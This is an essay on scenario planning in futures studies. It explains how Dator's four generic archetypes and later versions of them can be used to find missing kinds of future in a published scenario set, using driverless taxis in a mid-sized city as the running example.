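# Generic archetypes of the future as a check for missing kinds of scenario

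## Scenario sets and the futures they leave out

A generic archetype of the future is a broad class of outcome, such as continued growth or collapse, that covers many different stories about the future. The idea comes from futures studies, which examines how people imagine the future and helps organisations prepare for it. Some practitioners write one story for each archetype on a list. One can also use the list to check a study's published stories, by sorting them by archetype and looking for archetypes that have none.

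A scenario is a coherent story about how the future could unfold, offered as a possibility and not as a prediction. One might be built around the idea that by 2040 driverless taxis carry four in ten passengers in a mid-sized city, and the council has turned half its car parks into housing. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, borrowed the word from Hollywood after the studios had switched to "screenplay".

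Almost since scenario planning began, people have complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested this complaint by collecting 77 definitions and counting their words, and found more agreement than they had been led to expect. A scenario is a narrative about the future and forces outside the planner's control, and it should be plausible and free of contradictions. It also belongs to a group of alternatives that differ meaningfully from one another. That last requirement is the least prominent, with words for difference making up only 23 of the 378 key terms counted.

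A scenario set is the small group of scenarios that one study publishes together to represent the range of possible futures. Streit, Felknor and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being*, write that two to six scenarios are usually recommended per project, but that the number matters less than whether each one is plausible and offers something new.

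### Three scenarios, one family

Suppose the transport department of that mid-sized city commissions a set of scenarios on driverless taxis in 2040. The taxis carry 10% of all trips in the slow scenario, 40% in the medium one and 80% in the fast one. The winners differ, but in all three the technology works, the law permits it, the operators stay in business and the city keeps growing. No scenario includes a ban after a run of fatal accidents, or a flood or long depression that empties the streets. And none has cheap automated travel dispersing the city's population by letting people live three hours away and sleep on the way to work.

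A scenario family is a class of scenarios that share the same basic outcome and logic. Variants are scenarios in the same family that differ only in degree or detail. The department has paid for three variants of one family. A scenario in which voters ban the taxis would belong to a different family.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Scenarios in the Horizons Foresight Method* (2016), a government training module, lists this kind of set among the common methods under the nickname "three bears", in which the change is small, medium or large. Jim Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, reserves the term "alternative futures" for images that differ fundamentally. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), he excludes high, medium and low versions of a single set of variables, and he excludes sets of five or seven such versions for the same reason. He offers this as a distinction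 and not as a criticism, which seems fair, because slow, medium and fast stories are the right ones if the department only wants to know how many charging points to build.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has grouped scenarios into families on a much larger scale. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) and Post-SRES Mitigation Scenarios* defines a family as scenarios with a similar storyline about population, society, the economy and technical change, and a "group" as a variation within a family. One family, A1, has three groups, which differ in energy technology, with the other driving forces held constant. Growth in A1 is so rapid that small early differences can become very large by 2100. Variants within a family can therefore lie far apart on a graph. When the IPCC sorted the same scenarios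 by total emissions, scenarios with quite different driving forces landed in the same band, so counting the families in a set requires reading the stories as well as the numbers.

Six modelling teams produced 40 of these scenarios, in four families. The IPCC stated that they did not cover all possible futures. None of the 40 describes a global disaster, and none includes new policies aimed explicitly at the climate. The lack of climate policy was deliberate, because the scenarios were meant to show what emissions would be without it. A reader who saw only the number of scenarios could still easily have assumed that they covered every possibility.

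Whether a scenario is a variant or starts a new family is partly a matter of judgement. If the taxis carry 99% of trips, private cars disappear and the council rebuilds the centre without roads, the scenario has arguably changed enough to start a new family. A workable test is whether an assumption shared by all the other scenarios no longer holds.

### Two usual ways of building a set

A competent team would probably notice that slow, medium and fast scenarios are too much alike, and the common methods of building scenarios require more variety. The most popular is the two-axis method, which crosses two uncertain factors to get four scenarios. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen techniques and regretted that most practitioners do not know there are any besides the two-axis method. Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking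 the 2X2 scenario method*, note that researchers call this method the "standard" approach, but warn that it is less simple than it looks because planners interpret it in different ways.

The team begins by listing the forces that could shape its subject and grouping them into clusters. It ranks the clusters by how much they matter and by how uncertain they are, and the two that come out highest on both counts become the axes. For each axis the team names two extreme but plausible outcomes. Each of the four combinations then gets a story. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme, or UNDP, crosses the pace at which a society adopts technology with its level of social cohesion:

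| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **High cohesion** | A thriving digital society that includes everyone | A united society with stagnant technology |
| **Low cohesion** | Technological elites alongside marginalised communities | A divided world starved of innovation |

These four differ from one another far more than the three taxi scenarios do, but the choice of axes largely determines what the set can contain. "Slow adoption" specifies the pace but not the reason, so a society that decided to hold a technology back falls in the same column as one that could not afford it. None of the four includes a complete breakdown of society.

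A third axis does not necessarily help. Streit and colleagues describe a World Economic Forum set on the future of work that crossed three factors to produce eight scenarios for 2030. One factor was the rate of technological change, which was either "steady" or "accelerating". Neither option allows for technological change that slows down or stops, so none of the eight scenarios covers that possibility.

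Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) argue in *N-factorial scenarios* that two poles divide up a whole range only if they exclude each other and leave nothing out, and that the poles in published matrices often overlap and leave part of the range uncovered. Their example is Bodrožić and Adler's matrix on digital transformation, in which one axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy and the other from business-process management to a style built on community and collaboration. Roth and colleagues treated the four poles as yes-or-no questions, which gives 16 combinations. The published matrix contains four of them, and Bodrožić and Adler passed over the other twelve without comment. Twelve overstates what is missing, because some of the combinations are hard to picture, such as a government that is both hands-off and proactive. Roth and colleagues also find it understandable that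 designers skip the case in which none of the four factors is present. Their criticism of the policy axis is harder to dismiss. The axis stops at proactive policy and so leaves out socialist central planning, which lies further along the same line.

Morphological analysis removes the two-factor limit. The team lists as many factors as it likes, gives each a list of possible states, and forms every combination that takes one state from each factor. Bishop and colleagues point out that the two-axis matrix is a small case of this method. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and seven factors with six states each give 279,936.

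Nobody can read through that many, so analysts compare the states in pairs. "The city has banned driverless taxis" and "driverless taxis carry 80% of trips" cannot both be true, and ruling out that pair removes every combination that contains it. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three grounds for ruling out a pair: a logical contradiction, a judgement that the two states are very unlikely to occur together, and a normative objection, which analysts should use with care and label as such. The combinations that remain are often a tenth or even a hundredth of the original field.

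Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes a Norwegian defence planning exercise in which a group of experts set out to cover every external threat to the country's security. They chose four factors: who acts (four options), with what goal (four), by what method (eight) and with what means (six). These gave 768 combinations. The group made 176 pairwise judgements, which left 12 combinations, and merged these into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations. Each class corresponds to a family and can hold any number of variants, which are specific cases that differ in scale, timetable or line of advance.

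One of the 176 judgements had large effects. The experts ruled out a state taking control of the whole of Norway because Russia was the only candidate they could identify, and they considered its forces unequal to the task, then and for the foreseeable future. They also reasoned that nobody could overthrow the Norwegian government without controlling the whole territory, so they removed every combination with regime change as its goal, 192 of the original 768. Many of those would have failed on other grounds, but conquest as a kind of future was excluded because of an assessment of one country's army. That assessment may well have been right. An advantage of the method is that it records the judgement, so anyone who disagrees can reverse it and see which combinations return. Johansen recommends testing alternative judgements in this way. He also concedes that nobody can be certain the field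 was complete to begin with, and a factor that none of the experts thought of would not appear in the record.

### A list from outside the set

Both methods use factors the team has chosen. If the team never thought of a ban, or assumed the economy would keep growing, reworking those factors will only produce more combinations of them. Such gaps are easier to see from outside.

The archetype check therefore compares a finished set of scenarios with a list of families that other people drew up independently. An archetype is a family defined in advance, in terms general enough to fit any subject. "Collapse", for example, can apply to a city, a fishery or a currency. UNDP describes archetypes as recurring patterns in the way the future could unfold. A typology is a list of archetypes meant to divide up the whole range of futures, and Dator's four (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation)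 are a widely used example. The person running the check identifies each scenario's basic outcome and logic, assigns the scenario to an archetype, and sees which archetypes have no scenarios. All three taxi scenarios would go under continued growth.

The comparison is useful because the list of archetypes is independent of the scenarios. A team that wrote its own list afterwards would tend to write one that its scenarios fill. An independent list can still be incomplete. Ritchey remarks that typologies are themselves small morphological models, usually with two dimensions, so they can have gaps for the same reasons as scenario sets. An archetype with no matching scenario may also be a deliberate omission, as when the IPCC left out climate policy and explained why.

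A missing family does most harm when people use the set to test plans. Policy advisers call this wind tunnelling. They take a proposed policy and ask how it would fare in each scenario. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells its officials that they need an existing set of scenarios before starting. The UK Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) provides a grid template with policy options down the side and scenarios along the top, and the user marks each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work". British departments are now advised to test their plans in a similar way against five government scenarios on AI, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

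The city's transport department might use such a grid to decide what to do with its bus depots. The last column is the scenario that it never commissioned:

| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Ban after accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the depots | Modify | Robust | Robust | Will not work |
| Lease the depots out for five years at a time | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |

With only the first three columns, selling looks sound. It raises far more money than leasing, and its one weak result would only require a later sale date. Adding a "very slow" and a "very fast" scenario would hardly change this result. The department could carry out the test correctly and still end up with no taxis and nowhere to keep its buses, because the test only shows whether a plan is robust in the scenarios included in the grid. The gap also makes leasing look worse than it should, because leasing costs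 the city money in every future it has examined, and the one future in which that expense is worthwhile has been left out.

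## Dator's four generic futures

Jim Dator set out to predict the future and at first assumed that computer models would let him do it accurately, as he recalls in *Manoa's images of the futures* (2017). He changed his mind after reading other people's forecasts, which contradicted one another but made sense to anyone who accepted their premises. Some described a prosperous post-industrial society, and others a badly polluted world short of energy. He could find no basis for calling one correct and the rest wrong, so he began to study the forecasts themselves, which he calls images of the future.

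Dator's 2009 paper describes how he collected images of the future. He read corporate and government long-range plans, politicians' statements and books about the future. He looked at laws and regulations for the future they implied, and at the closing chapters of books on other subjects, where authors often speculate. He also drew on science fiction, opinion polls and what his students and audiences told him. He considered many ways of organising the images and ended up with four piles, which he thinks cover all of them except the "flat" images of societies that expect little or no change.

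These were his own judgements, and the paper gives no count of the images or of how many were hard to place. In a 1998 article, he concedes that any sorting "does violence to the richness" of the material. The Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation, quotes the article in *A Methodological Interlude*.

The idea goes back to the 1970s. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies opened in 1971 at the University of Hawaii's Manoa campus. The approach that Dator and his students developed there is called the Manoa School. An entry in *A Futures Timeline* places his model of images of social change in a 1979 volume, *Perspectives on Cross-Cultural Psychology*. In his selected works, *Jim Dator* (2019), Dator writes that the school has insisted on alternative futures since the mid-1970s, and cites his own 1979 work. Clement Bezold wrote in the Journal of Futures Studies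 in 2009 that Dator had used the four archetypes for three decades. Jones (2019), in *When Things Fall Apart*, names the Institute for Alternative Futures, RAND and the research institute SRI International as co-developers.

### What the believers in each future think

Dator defines each archetype by the reasons people give for expecting or wanting it. Continued growth is by far the most common of the four, because almost every official statement about the future assumes it. Dator writes that modern governments, schools and organisations all aim to build a vibrant economy and keep it growing forever. If the economy is stagnant or shrinking, the same image becomes "renewed" growth.

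People who expect collapse think that the economy cannot keep growing on a finite planet, or that something else will bring down the present order. Dator's list of causes includes resource exhaustion, moral decline, a failure of will, invasion, pandemics and meteors. The result may be human extinction or a lower stage of development. Collapse can also be local, since communities and organisations disappear every day. Some people welcome it as a way out of the rat race. *Alternative Futures for Forest-Based Nanomaterials* (Bengston, Dator and colleagues, 2016) calls this hopeful version "New Beginnings".

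Discipline covers two concerns about growth. Some people do not want it, because it destroys places, customs and values that matter more to them than new possessions. Others might welcome growth, given how many people are poor, but believe that limited resources and accumulating waste will stop it. Both groups want society to concentrate on survival and fair distribution, or to organise life around a set of values. Dator's examples range from Christian charity and the Hawaiian idea of aloha to Juche, North Korea's state ideology.

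Dator said in 2017 that discipline is overwhelmingly voluntary, though that range suggests a good deal of coercion at one end. His example was the Science Council of Canada, which tried in the late 1970s to turn a "Consumer Society" into a "Conserver Society". Bengston and colleagues acknowledge that discipline may be authoritarian, but also point to churches and religious orders, which people join willingly.

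Transformation is the future expected by people who think technology will change humanity itself. Dator names robotics and artificial intelligence first, then genetic engineering, nanotechnology, teleportation and space settlement. Humans take on a "posthuman" form, and intelligent life spreads from a wholly artificial Earth into the solar system. The definition has shifted. In 1998 transformation could be "high tech" or "high spirit", the 2009 paper mentions only technology, and the 2016 study brought back spiritual revolution as a possible cause. A worldwide religious awakening that produced new forms of society would count as transformation under the 1998 and 2016 definitions.

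Scenarios that include AI can belong to different generic futures. Dator's 2009 reading list puts Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation. Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which warns that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end humanity, is under collapse. An essay on sustaining progress by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is under continued growth. The list sorts works by the future they describe rather than by author, so the American politician Newt Gingrich appears under both growth and discipline.

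### Deriving the four futures of a subject

Dator also uses the four archetypes to write new scenarios, a method he calls deductive forecasting. The forecaster learns the history and present state of a subject, then works out what it would look like in each of the four kinds of society. Dator's example is the family, which would have different characteristics in a society of continued growth than after a collapse.

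The method is easy to apply to the driverless taxis. Under continued growth, the taxis carry most trips and the operators expand into the suburbs. After a collapse, spare parts stop arriving and residents strip the cars for their batteries. Under discipline, the city saves energy by reserving the taxis for people who cannot walk or cycle. After a transformation, machines do nearly all the work and few people have a job to travel to. Any set of scenarios written this way will pass the archetype check, so a pass is informative only when the writers did not start from the list.

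Dator has used a short version with students at the International Space University in Strasbourg. He divides them at random into five groups, and each group reads a few paragraphs about one future:

1. The United States dominates the world by military force, has abolished its multilateral agreements, and severely restricts individual rights at home.
2. Transnational corporations run a very wealthy world with excellent infrastructure and a gigantic underclass.
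3. Terrorism, the war on terrorism and environmental change have caused a long depression, and the rich have withdrawn into walled cities.
4. After a brief dark age, people live in small self-sufficient communities, some religious and some built around other ways of life.
5. Artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work, and the old political and economic systems have lost their importance.

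The five texts describe societies without mentioning a rocket or a space agency, and the students have to work out what each society would do about space.

Dator counts the first two as variations on continued growth, and says that a set sometimes needs more than four futures to capture the main hopes and concerns of the day. The first fits the growth category awkwardly because the country in it promotes common values derived from the Bible, which sounds like his description of discipline. He presumably classes it as growth because American power keeps expanding, but another reader could reasonably disagree.

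The 2016 forestry study shows the full method in use. Two researchers from the US Forest Service and two from the University of Hawaii, including Dator, worked from September 2014 to July 2015, almost entirely through online meetings. They studied wood-based nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles of wood and could be used in products such as body armour, compostable electronics and paint-on solar panels.

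The team began with a theory of social change, in this case that technology is the main cause. They used it to identify the driving forces that had shaped American forestry, including population, energy, the environment and government, and traced the history of each. They then gave each force a different value in each of the four futures and added emerging issues that might interrupt the trends. They had to support every detail with a research paper or other credible evidence. These are the first eight of sixteen steps, and the other eight turn the scenarios into a preferred future, a plan and a permanent foresight programme.

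The scenarios look back from 2050:

| | Growth | Collapse | Discipline | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | Cheap again, from polar oil, shale gas, nuclear power and renewables | Scarce and unreliable | Local sun, wind, water and wood | Free and abundant |
| **Government** | The United States carries on | The central government has failed | Self-governing city-states with a limited central government | Nation-states have disappeared |
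| **Wood nanomaterials** | Replace oil-based materials in cars, computers and much else | Research stopped after attacks on the laboratories and a loss of funding | Let communities make what they need on the spot | Help to create material abundance |
| **Care of the forests** | The Forest Service, with a separate continental agency to fight fires | A guild of volunteers, who face fire, poachers and bandits | "District Rangers", who also enforce social rules | "The Sylvans", successors to the Forest Service and similar agencies |

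The nanomaterials succeed in three of the four futures, including the disciplined one, which the team describes as high-tech. Discipline in Dator's sense is a way of organising society and can include much advanced technology. The four futures are therefore not ordered from less technology to more.

The rule about evidence is a useful restraint on Dator's second law of the future, that any useful idea about the future "should appear to be ridiculous", but it does not make the scenarios likely. The references for the transformation scenario include Kurzweil and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, which shows only that serious people have argued for something of the kind. Bengston and colleagues' criticism of their own field is better supported. They write that long-range forecasts in forestry had projected past trends and stayed within a narrow range of business-as-usual futures, leaving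 three of the four archetypes largely unexamined.

### Two workshops in Hawaii

In Dator's experience, most people start by assuming that the future will be a continuation of the present. He tries to loosen that assumption with exercises that place people in a different future. The sample instructions, which include "This is your life" and "Love it, because you can't leave it," ask participants to make the best of that future.

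The most elaborate version took place in Honolulu in August 2006, at the launch of the state's Hawaii 2050 sustainability project. According to The Tyee's *What 1970s Can Teach Us About Inventing New Economy* (2014), Hawaii was then importing up to 90% of its food and generating 90% of its electricity from imported oil, and the state planned to ask 10,500 citizens what a sustainable society might look like in 2050.

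More than 500 people came to the launch, in an old Dole pineapple cannery. Jake Dunagan and Stuart Candy had led the work of turning four large rooms into the four archetypes, using sounds and objects from an imagined 2050. People went in without any preparation, and "representatives from the future" led them through activities for 45 minutes. Each group then spent another 45 minutes in a very different future, so everybody experienced two of the four. Scribes recorded the participants' answers for later stages of the project. Dator does not report whether the experience changed anyone's expectations.

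The Hawaii Office of Planning sponsored a smaller workshop in 2011, at which officials, scientists and business representatives discussed how the state should adapt to climate change by 2060. Each participant again spent time in two of four futures. In the disciplined one, the government issues every citizen a Resource Access Card, and universities limit students' drinking and encourage green tea. The organisers looked for answers that came up in all four futures and turned them into policy recommendations. This is close to wind tunnelling, except that the organisers drew policies from the scenarios instead of testing existing policies against them. Agreement across such different futures is some evidence that a policy is robust, although the groups were not independent, since they shared participants.

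### The "new normal"

Dator later decided that some conditions belong in every future, and named them in *The Unholy Trinity, Plus One* (Dator, 2009). The trinity, as he explains in an interview with Ian Yeoman, *Tourism in Hawaii 1776‐2076*, is the end of cheap and plentiful energy, a deeply unstable environment, and a world economy that works badly. The "plus one" is the lack of any government that governs satisfactorily. In *Four images of the future*, adapted from a 2013 address, Dator argues that these four areas have shifted so far that all thinking about the future must take account of them.

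In *"New beginnings" within a new normal for the four futures*, Dator (2014) argues that the period of history that depended on cheap energy, a benign environment, effective government and continued growth is over, and that people should treat its end as an opportunity. He revises the method to reflect this, keeping the four archetypes but requiring each to incorporate the new conditions. The paper closes with a scenario by Michael Miller, a graduate student, in which oil, imported food and tourists have stopped coming to Hawaii and it has become self-sufficient and prosperous again.

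The revision keeps scenarios from ignoring problems that already exist, but it also gives all four futures the same assumptions, which tends to hide a missing family. A future in which solar power makes energy cheaper than ever would not fit in the revised set. It is also hard to see what continued growth can mean if the age of continued growth has ended. Dator and his co-authors did not apply the revision strictly in the forestry study, which appeared two years later. Its growth scenario has an unstable climate, but energy is cheap again and the economy is booming. That looser practice seems better for checking a set, because the four futures can differ on energy.

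### Testing the rules

Dator attaches several rules to the archetypes, and the check depends most on the one that every set must include at least one future of each kind. Without this rule, clients tend to leave out collapse. Dator says that for most of his career people did not want to consider collapse, especially for their own organisation, and that many futurists who use similar lists leave it out for that reason.

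The rule makes sense for a workshop meant to widen people's thinking. It is too strict as a standard for all scenario sets, because some, such as the IPCC's emissions scenarios, were made for a narrower purpose. It is also easy to satisfy superficially, for example by adding one thin paragraph about collapse.

A second rule is that no archetype is a best or worst case. Continued growth can be grim. In the 2011 workshop's version, a corporation reports cheerfully to its shareholders from a Hawaii where the richest 0.05% of the population claims more than 90% of the island's wealth. Some people also benefit from collapse, and Dator observes that lawyers, doctors and police officers already earn good livings from other people's disasters. The rule protects against the common mistake of putting every unpleasant scenario under collapse. It fails for extinction, which Dator's 2009 definition of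 collapse includes. He says that people should always find a way to live successfully in whatever happens, but nobody could do so after extinction. The organisers of the 2011 workshop avoided this problem by excluding extinction from their definition of collapse.

Dator excludes high, medium and low versions of the same variables because his archetypes differ in their basic view of the world and are not variations on common themes. Two scenarios can still share every variable and belong to different families, as the forestry team's do. The team gave the same driving forces different values in each future, but the values change together, for reasons specific to that future. Energy, for example, is local in the disciplined society because its people have chosen to live within limits, and scarce in the collapsed one because the systems that supplied it have failed.

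### Are the four equally likely?

Dator's rule about probability is the hardest to defend. He wrote in 2009 that, in the long run, all four archetypes "have equal probabilities of happening" and so deserve equal consideration. In 1998 he had said only that terms such as "the most likely" were irrelevant to his teaching. In 2011 he told the Hawaii workshop that no future was more or less likely than any other. The 2016 study recommends treating the four as "potentially equal in possibility", which is a weaker claim. Groups using his own worksheet also have to say how probable their future is, which is odd if all four are equally probable.

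Our inability to predict the future does not show that the four archetypes are equally likely. Giving each an equal share also makes the probabilities depend on how one draws up the list. Growth gets a quarter if the four archetypes have equal shares, but two-fifths if the five space futures do. Splitting collapse into extinction and decline would raise its share in the same way.

History might provide better support if the four outcomes had occurred about equally often. In 2017 Dator noted that some countries have had 200 years of fairly steady growth while others have gone through long periods of collapse or discipline. He did not count the cases, but his examples suggest that outcomes differ greatly between places.

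Bengston and colleagues quote Herman Kahn as saying, "The most likely future isn't." Kahn is right that even the most likely future may have less than an even chance, but this doesn't mean that all four futures are equally likely. If growth had a 40% chance and the other three had 30%, 20% and 10%, growth would probably not happen, but it would still be four times as likely as the least likely future.

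The phrase "in the long run" creates a further problem, because extinction is the only permanent outcome. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand every year, the chance of it having happened would be about 5% after 50 years and 63% after a thousand. Dator normally looks 20 to 50 years ahead, so he probably does not mean a thousand years, but shares that were equal at one date would probably not stay equal.

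Treating the four futures equally is a sensible rule for workshops, because people who hear that one future is the most likely will plan for it and treat the others as a formality. Some of Dator's colleagues don't follow this rule. The Institute for Alternative Futures, which he co-founded, has clients write a "most likely" scenario, usually close to continued growth, along with a challenging one and one or two visionary ones.

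A missing family can matter even if its probability is quite low, as long as it is possible and would change a decision, so the archetype check does not need equal probabilities either. Suppose that selling the city's bus depots earns $20 million more than leasing them out if driverless taxis succeed, but leaves the city $200 million worse off if voters ban the taxis. Leasing is the better choice on average if the chance of a ban is above one in eleven, or about 9%, so a 15% chance is enough. If the chance were only 2%, selling would be better, but a planner who assumed 25% because Dator's list has four entries would mistakenly keep the depots.

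## Telling discipline, stagnation and collapse apart

An archetype check can go wrong even with a good list, because two people may put the same scenario under different headings. Suppose driverless taxis in the mid-sized city reach 20% of trips in 2030 and still carry 20% in 2040. Continued growth seems wrong because the share hasn't grown for ten years, and collapse seems wrong because the taxis still run. That leaves discipline, but nobody in the scenario has chosen to limit growth. Other futures researchers have rewritten Dator's definitions, and the archetype that fits a scenario like this one depends on whose version is used.

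### The Houston versions

The foresight programme at the University of Houston turned Dator's four kinds of society into four patterns of change that can apply to any topic. It treats the topic as a system, loosely defined as the current way of doing things. Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, define the patterns roughly as follows:

| Archetype | What happens to the system |
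|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Present trends continue without a major disturbance |
| **Collapse** | The system sinks into dysfunction, such as a recession or economic stagnation |
| **New equilibrium** | Something challenges the system, which survives by compromising, as when governments bailed out banks in the Great Recession |
| **Transformation** | The old system cannot survive, and one with new rules replaces it |

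Collapse is much milder in the Houston archetypes than in Dator's, where it can go as far as extinction. New equilibrium replaces discipline but describes something different. A bank bailout, for example, is a compromise meant to restart growth, and has little to do with living within limits or organising life around a set of values. Hines and colleagues describe Dator's discipline as a values-driven type of transformation, so a city that gives up cars for religious reasons could count as discipline in Dator's scheme and transformation in the Houston one.

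Dator's 1998 article, as quoted by IFTF, suggests a way to tell discipline from transformation. A disciplined society usually rests on values that people consider ancient, traditional or natural, whereas transformation brings new forms of belief and behaviour. This test works well for a religious commune, but is less helpful for a treaty on a technology that did not exist a generation ago.

The line between collapse and new equilibrium is also unclear. A recession is an example of collapse, and a rescue during a recession is an example of new equilibrium, so which archetype applies depends on whether the rescue works. Hines and colleagues think the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Great Recession and Covid disrupted the existing system without collapsing it. They also ask whether some of the changes they labelled new equilibrium were really collapses.

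### How a team writes from the definitions

These difficulties matter less to people who are writing scenarios, as a project at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health shows. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* (Felknor, Streit and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff from ten of the institute's twelve divisions, laboratories and offices used the Houston versions to imagine the future of their field.

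They collected more than 240 early signs of change and condensed them into 119 trends, issues, plans and projections. They used these to identify eight driving forces, including advanced technology, data security and the virtual workplace. They then scored the effect of each force on every other from 1 (strongly contradictory) to 5 (strongly reinforcing), looking for any that made no difference and could be dropped, but found none.

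The team then split into four groups. Each group received one archetype and drafted a story of 400 to 600 words, considering all eight forces and choosing the most influential. A chart of what each force did in each future helped to keep the stories apart, and the team compared the drafts to make sure that they differed. One force, advanced technology, came out like this:

| Archetype | Title | Advanced technology |
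|---|---|---|
| **Continuation** | Boundaries Continue to Blur | Raises productivity faster than workers can retrain |
| **Collapse** | The Perfect Storm | Takes all manual jobs, while distrustful communities live with little technology |
| **New equilibrium** | Remote Controlled | Spreads slowly because of energy rules and a shortage of skills |
| **Transformation** | One World Health | Does nearly everything except social and artisanal work |

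Readers might struggle to sort these stories without their labels. In "Remote Controlled", people work from home, change jobs often and manage their own health risks, much as they do in the continuation story. The main limits on technology are deliberate energy rules and a presumably unintended shortage of skills. The low-technology communities in "The Perfect Storm" would look like examples of discipline if the story were about them.

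Other users have broadened new equilibrium further. Streit and colleagues, who also call it "constraint", include under it an OECD scenario in which governments concentrate on creating new jobs and industries. In UNDP's example, a government strictly controls migration to the cities, which somewhat limits personal freedom and innovation. When a check finds a new equilibrium in a set, someone still has to read the scenario to learn whether it involves any deliberate restraint.

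### Up, down, level and disjointed

A simpler approach is to treat the archetypes as lines on a graph. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes growth as a rising line, collapse as a falling line, discipline as a level line and transformation as a disjointed one. Anyone with a graph can apply this approach, but it leaves out the reasons for each future, which Dator used to sort them.

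Their paper is about the search for life on other planets. Astronomers looking for signs of alien technology have often assumed that a civilisation's energy use keeps growing for thousands of years. The paper widens the range of possibilities with ten scenarios for human technology 1,000 years from now.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used morphological analysis. They began with 16 combinations of economic, political and social conditions, of which three survived the consistency test, and gave each of the three an archetype:

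1. One ruler controls a hierarchical society in which most resources are scarce. They labelled this "discipline/collapse", because power becomes more concentrated while life gets worse for most people.
2. A few rulers control a similar society, which is the closest of the three to the present. They labelled this "growth/collapse", because both happen at some point in the thousand years.
3. Resources are abundant and people share power widely. They labelled this "transformation".

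Two of the three needed a mixed label. "Growth/collapse" covers events that happen one after the other, and "discipline/collapse" covers tighter control and a falling quality of life at the same time. A single line can follow only one quantity and have only one direction at a given date, so anyone who sorts by shape has to name the quantity and the date first.

Adding different kinds of technology to the three settings produced the ten final scenarios. Measured by energy use, four are still growing after 1,000 years and three have levelled off. Two have collapsed and then become stable, and one swings between growth and collapse. Setting these results against the original labels gives a surprising picture:

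| Original label | Growing | Level | Collapsed, then stable | Oscillating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discipline/collapse** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Growth/collapse** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Transformation** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Discipline is supposed to be the level line, but in the only scenario with discipline in its label, energy use rises by 0.12% a year, enough to more than triple in 1,000 years. The three level scenarios all come from the setting labelled transformation. In one of them, people have made Mars habitable and re-engineered all life on Earth to suit their tastes, and enthusiasts are fusing their bodies with artificial enhancements. It would be odd to call that scenario discipline just because its energy use has stopped rising.

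Haqq-Misra and colleagues assigned the labels early on to help them imagine each world, not to forecast energy use. They calculated energy use by multiplying the population by a fixed 75 gigajoules per person, so the lines in effect show population. The mismatch is still a good warning against judging a society by the shape of its line, because a society can change radically while its population stays constant.

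### Three ways to stay level

The graph of taxis carrying 20% of trips from 2030 to 2040 would look the same whatever stopped them from spreading. Voters who like their buses may have capped the number of taxis, although the operators could easily have run twice as many. Batteries may be scarce, or a mayor who distrusts the taxis may refuse to license any more. Or the taxis may never have worked well in snow, and the investors may have lost interest.

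The voters' cap is an example of restraint, the form of discipline in which people deliberately stop or limit a technology they could develop further. The trouble with snow is an example of stagnation, in which progress stops or fades without anyone choosing to stop it. Limits imposed by a ruler or by scarcity are harder to classify.

The mayor's refusal belongs under discipline because someone with the power to stop the taxis decided to. Marking it as imposed is useful, since it may last only as long as the mayor is in office. A shortage of batteries can lead to discipline or stagnation, depending on whether people reorganise their lives around it. It is a small case of discipline if the city rations its taxis and gives priority to people who cannot walk, and stagnation if the city has fewer taxis than it would like but carries on as before. If the buses and ambulances stop too, the shortage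 has led to collapse.

Dator's four piles have no clear place for stagnation. Stagnation differs slightly from the "flat" images he set aside, because it follows a period of progress, but his reasoning leaves it out as well. He writes that the world will remain unsettled until "either catastrophe or vision and policies" prevent further change of this kind. Catastrophe corresponds to collapse, and vision and policies correspond roughly to discipline. He does not mention the possibility that progress might stop without either.

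Later versions can accommodate stagnation, but they place it under different archetypes. The guidelines in Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6* replace Dator's four archetypes with incremental progress, incremental decline, transformation and "muddling through", in which people cope with change without improving anything. Stagnation fits well under muddling through, but a society that deliberately gives up a technology doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

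| Version | Where stagnation goes | Where restraint goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Dator** | No clear place | Discipline |
| **Houston** | Collapse | New equilibrium or transformation |
| **Shapes** | Discipline | Discipline |
| **Policy Horizons Canada** | Muddling through | No clear place |

Sorting by shape is the method most likely to hide a gap. The transport department could add the scenario about snow to its set, file it under discipline because the line is level, and conclude that it had covered a ban. But the two scenarios would test its plans differently, because a technology that fades gives the department several years to notice and buy back some bus depots, whereas a vote after a run of accidents could take the taxis off the road in a week.

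The check should therefore give stagnation its own heading. When a scenario levels off, asking whether the technology could have gone further and whether somebody with the power to stop it decided to do so will settle most cases. If both are true, the scenario belongs under discipline. Some published scenarios don't explain why they level off, and it is better to record that the reason is missing than to guess.

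Mixed labels also need a rule, since a scenario labelled "discipline/collapse" could fill two headings. Hines and colleagues sorted a set written for Dow Chemical in 2004 into one "baseline/collapse" scenario, two new equilibria and one transformation. They had a sensible reason to combine the labels, because an industry may already be in decline when the study begins. But the set contains no separate collapse scenario, and someone looking for gaps would want to know that.

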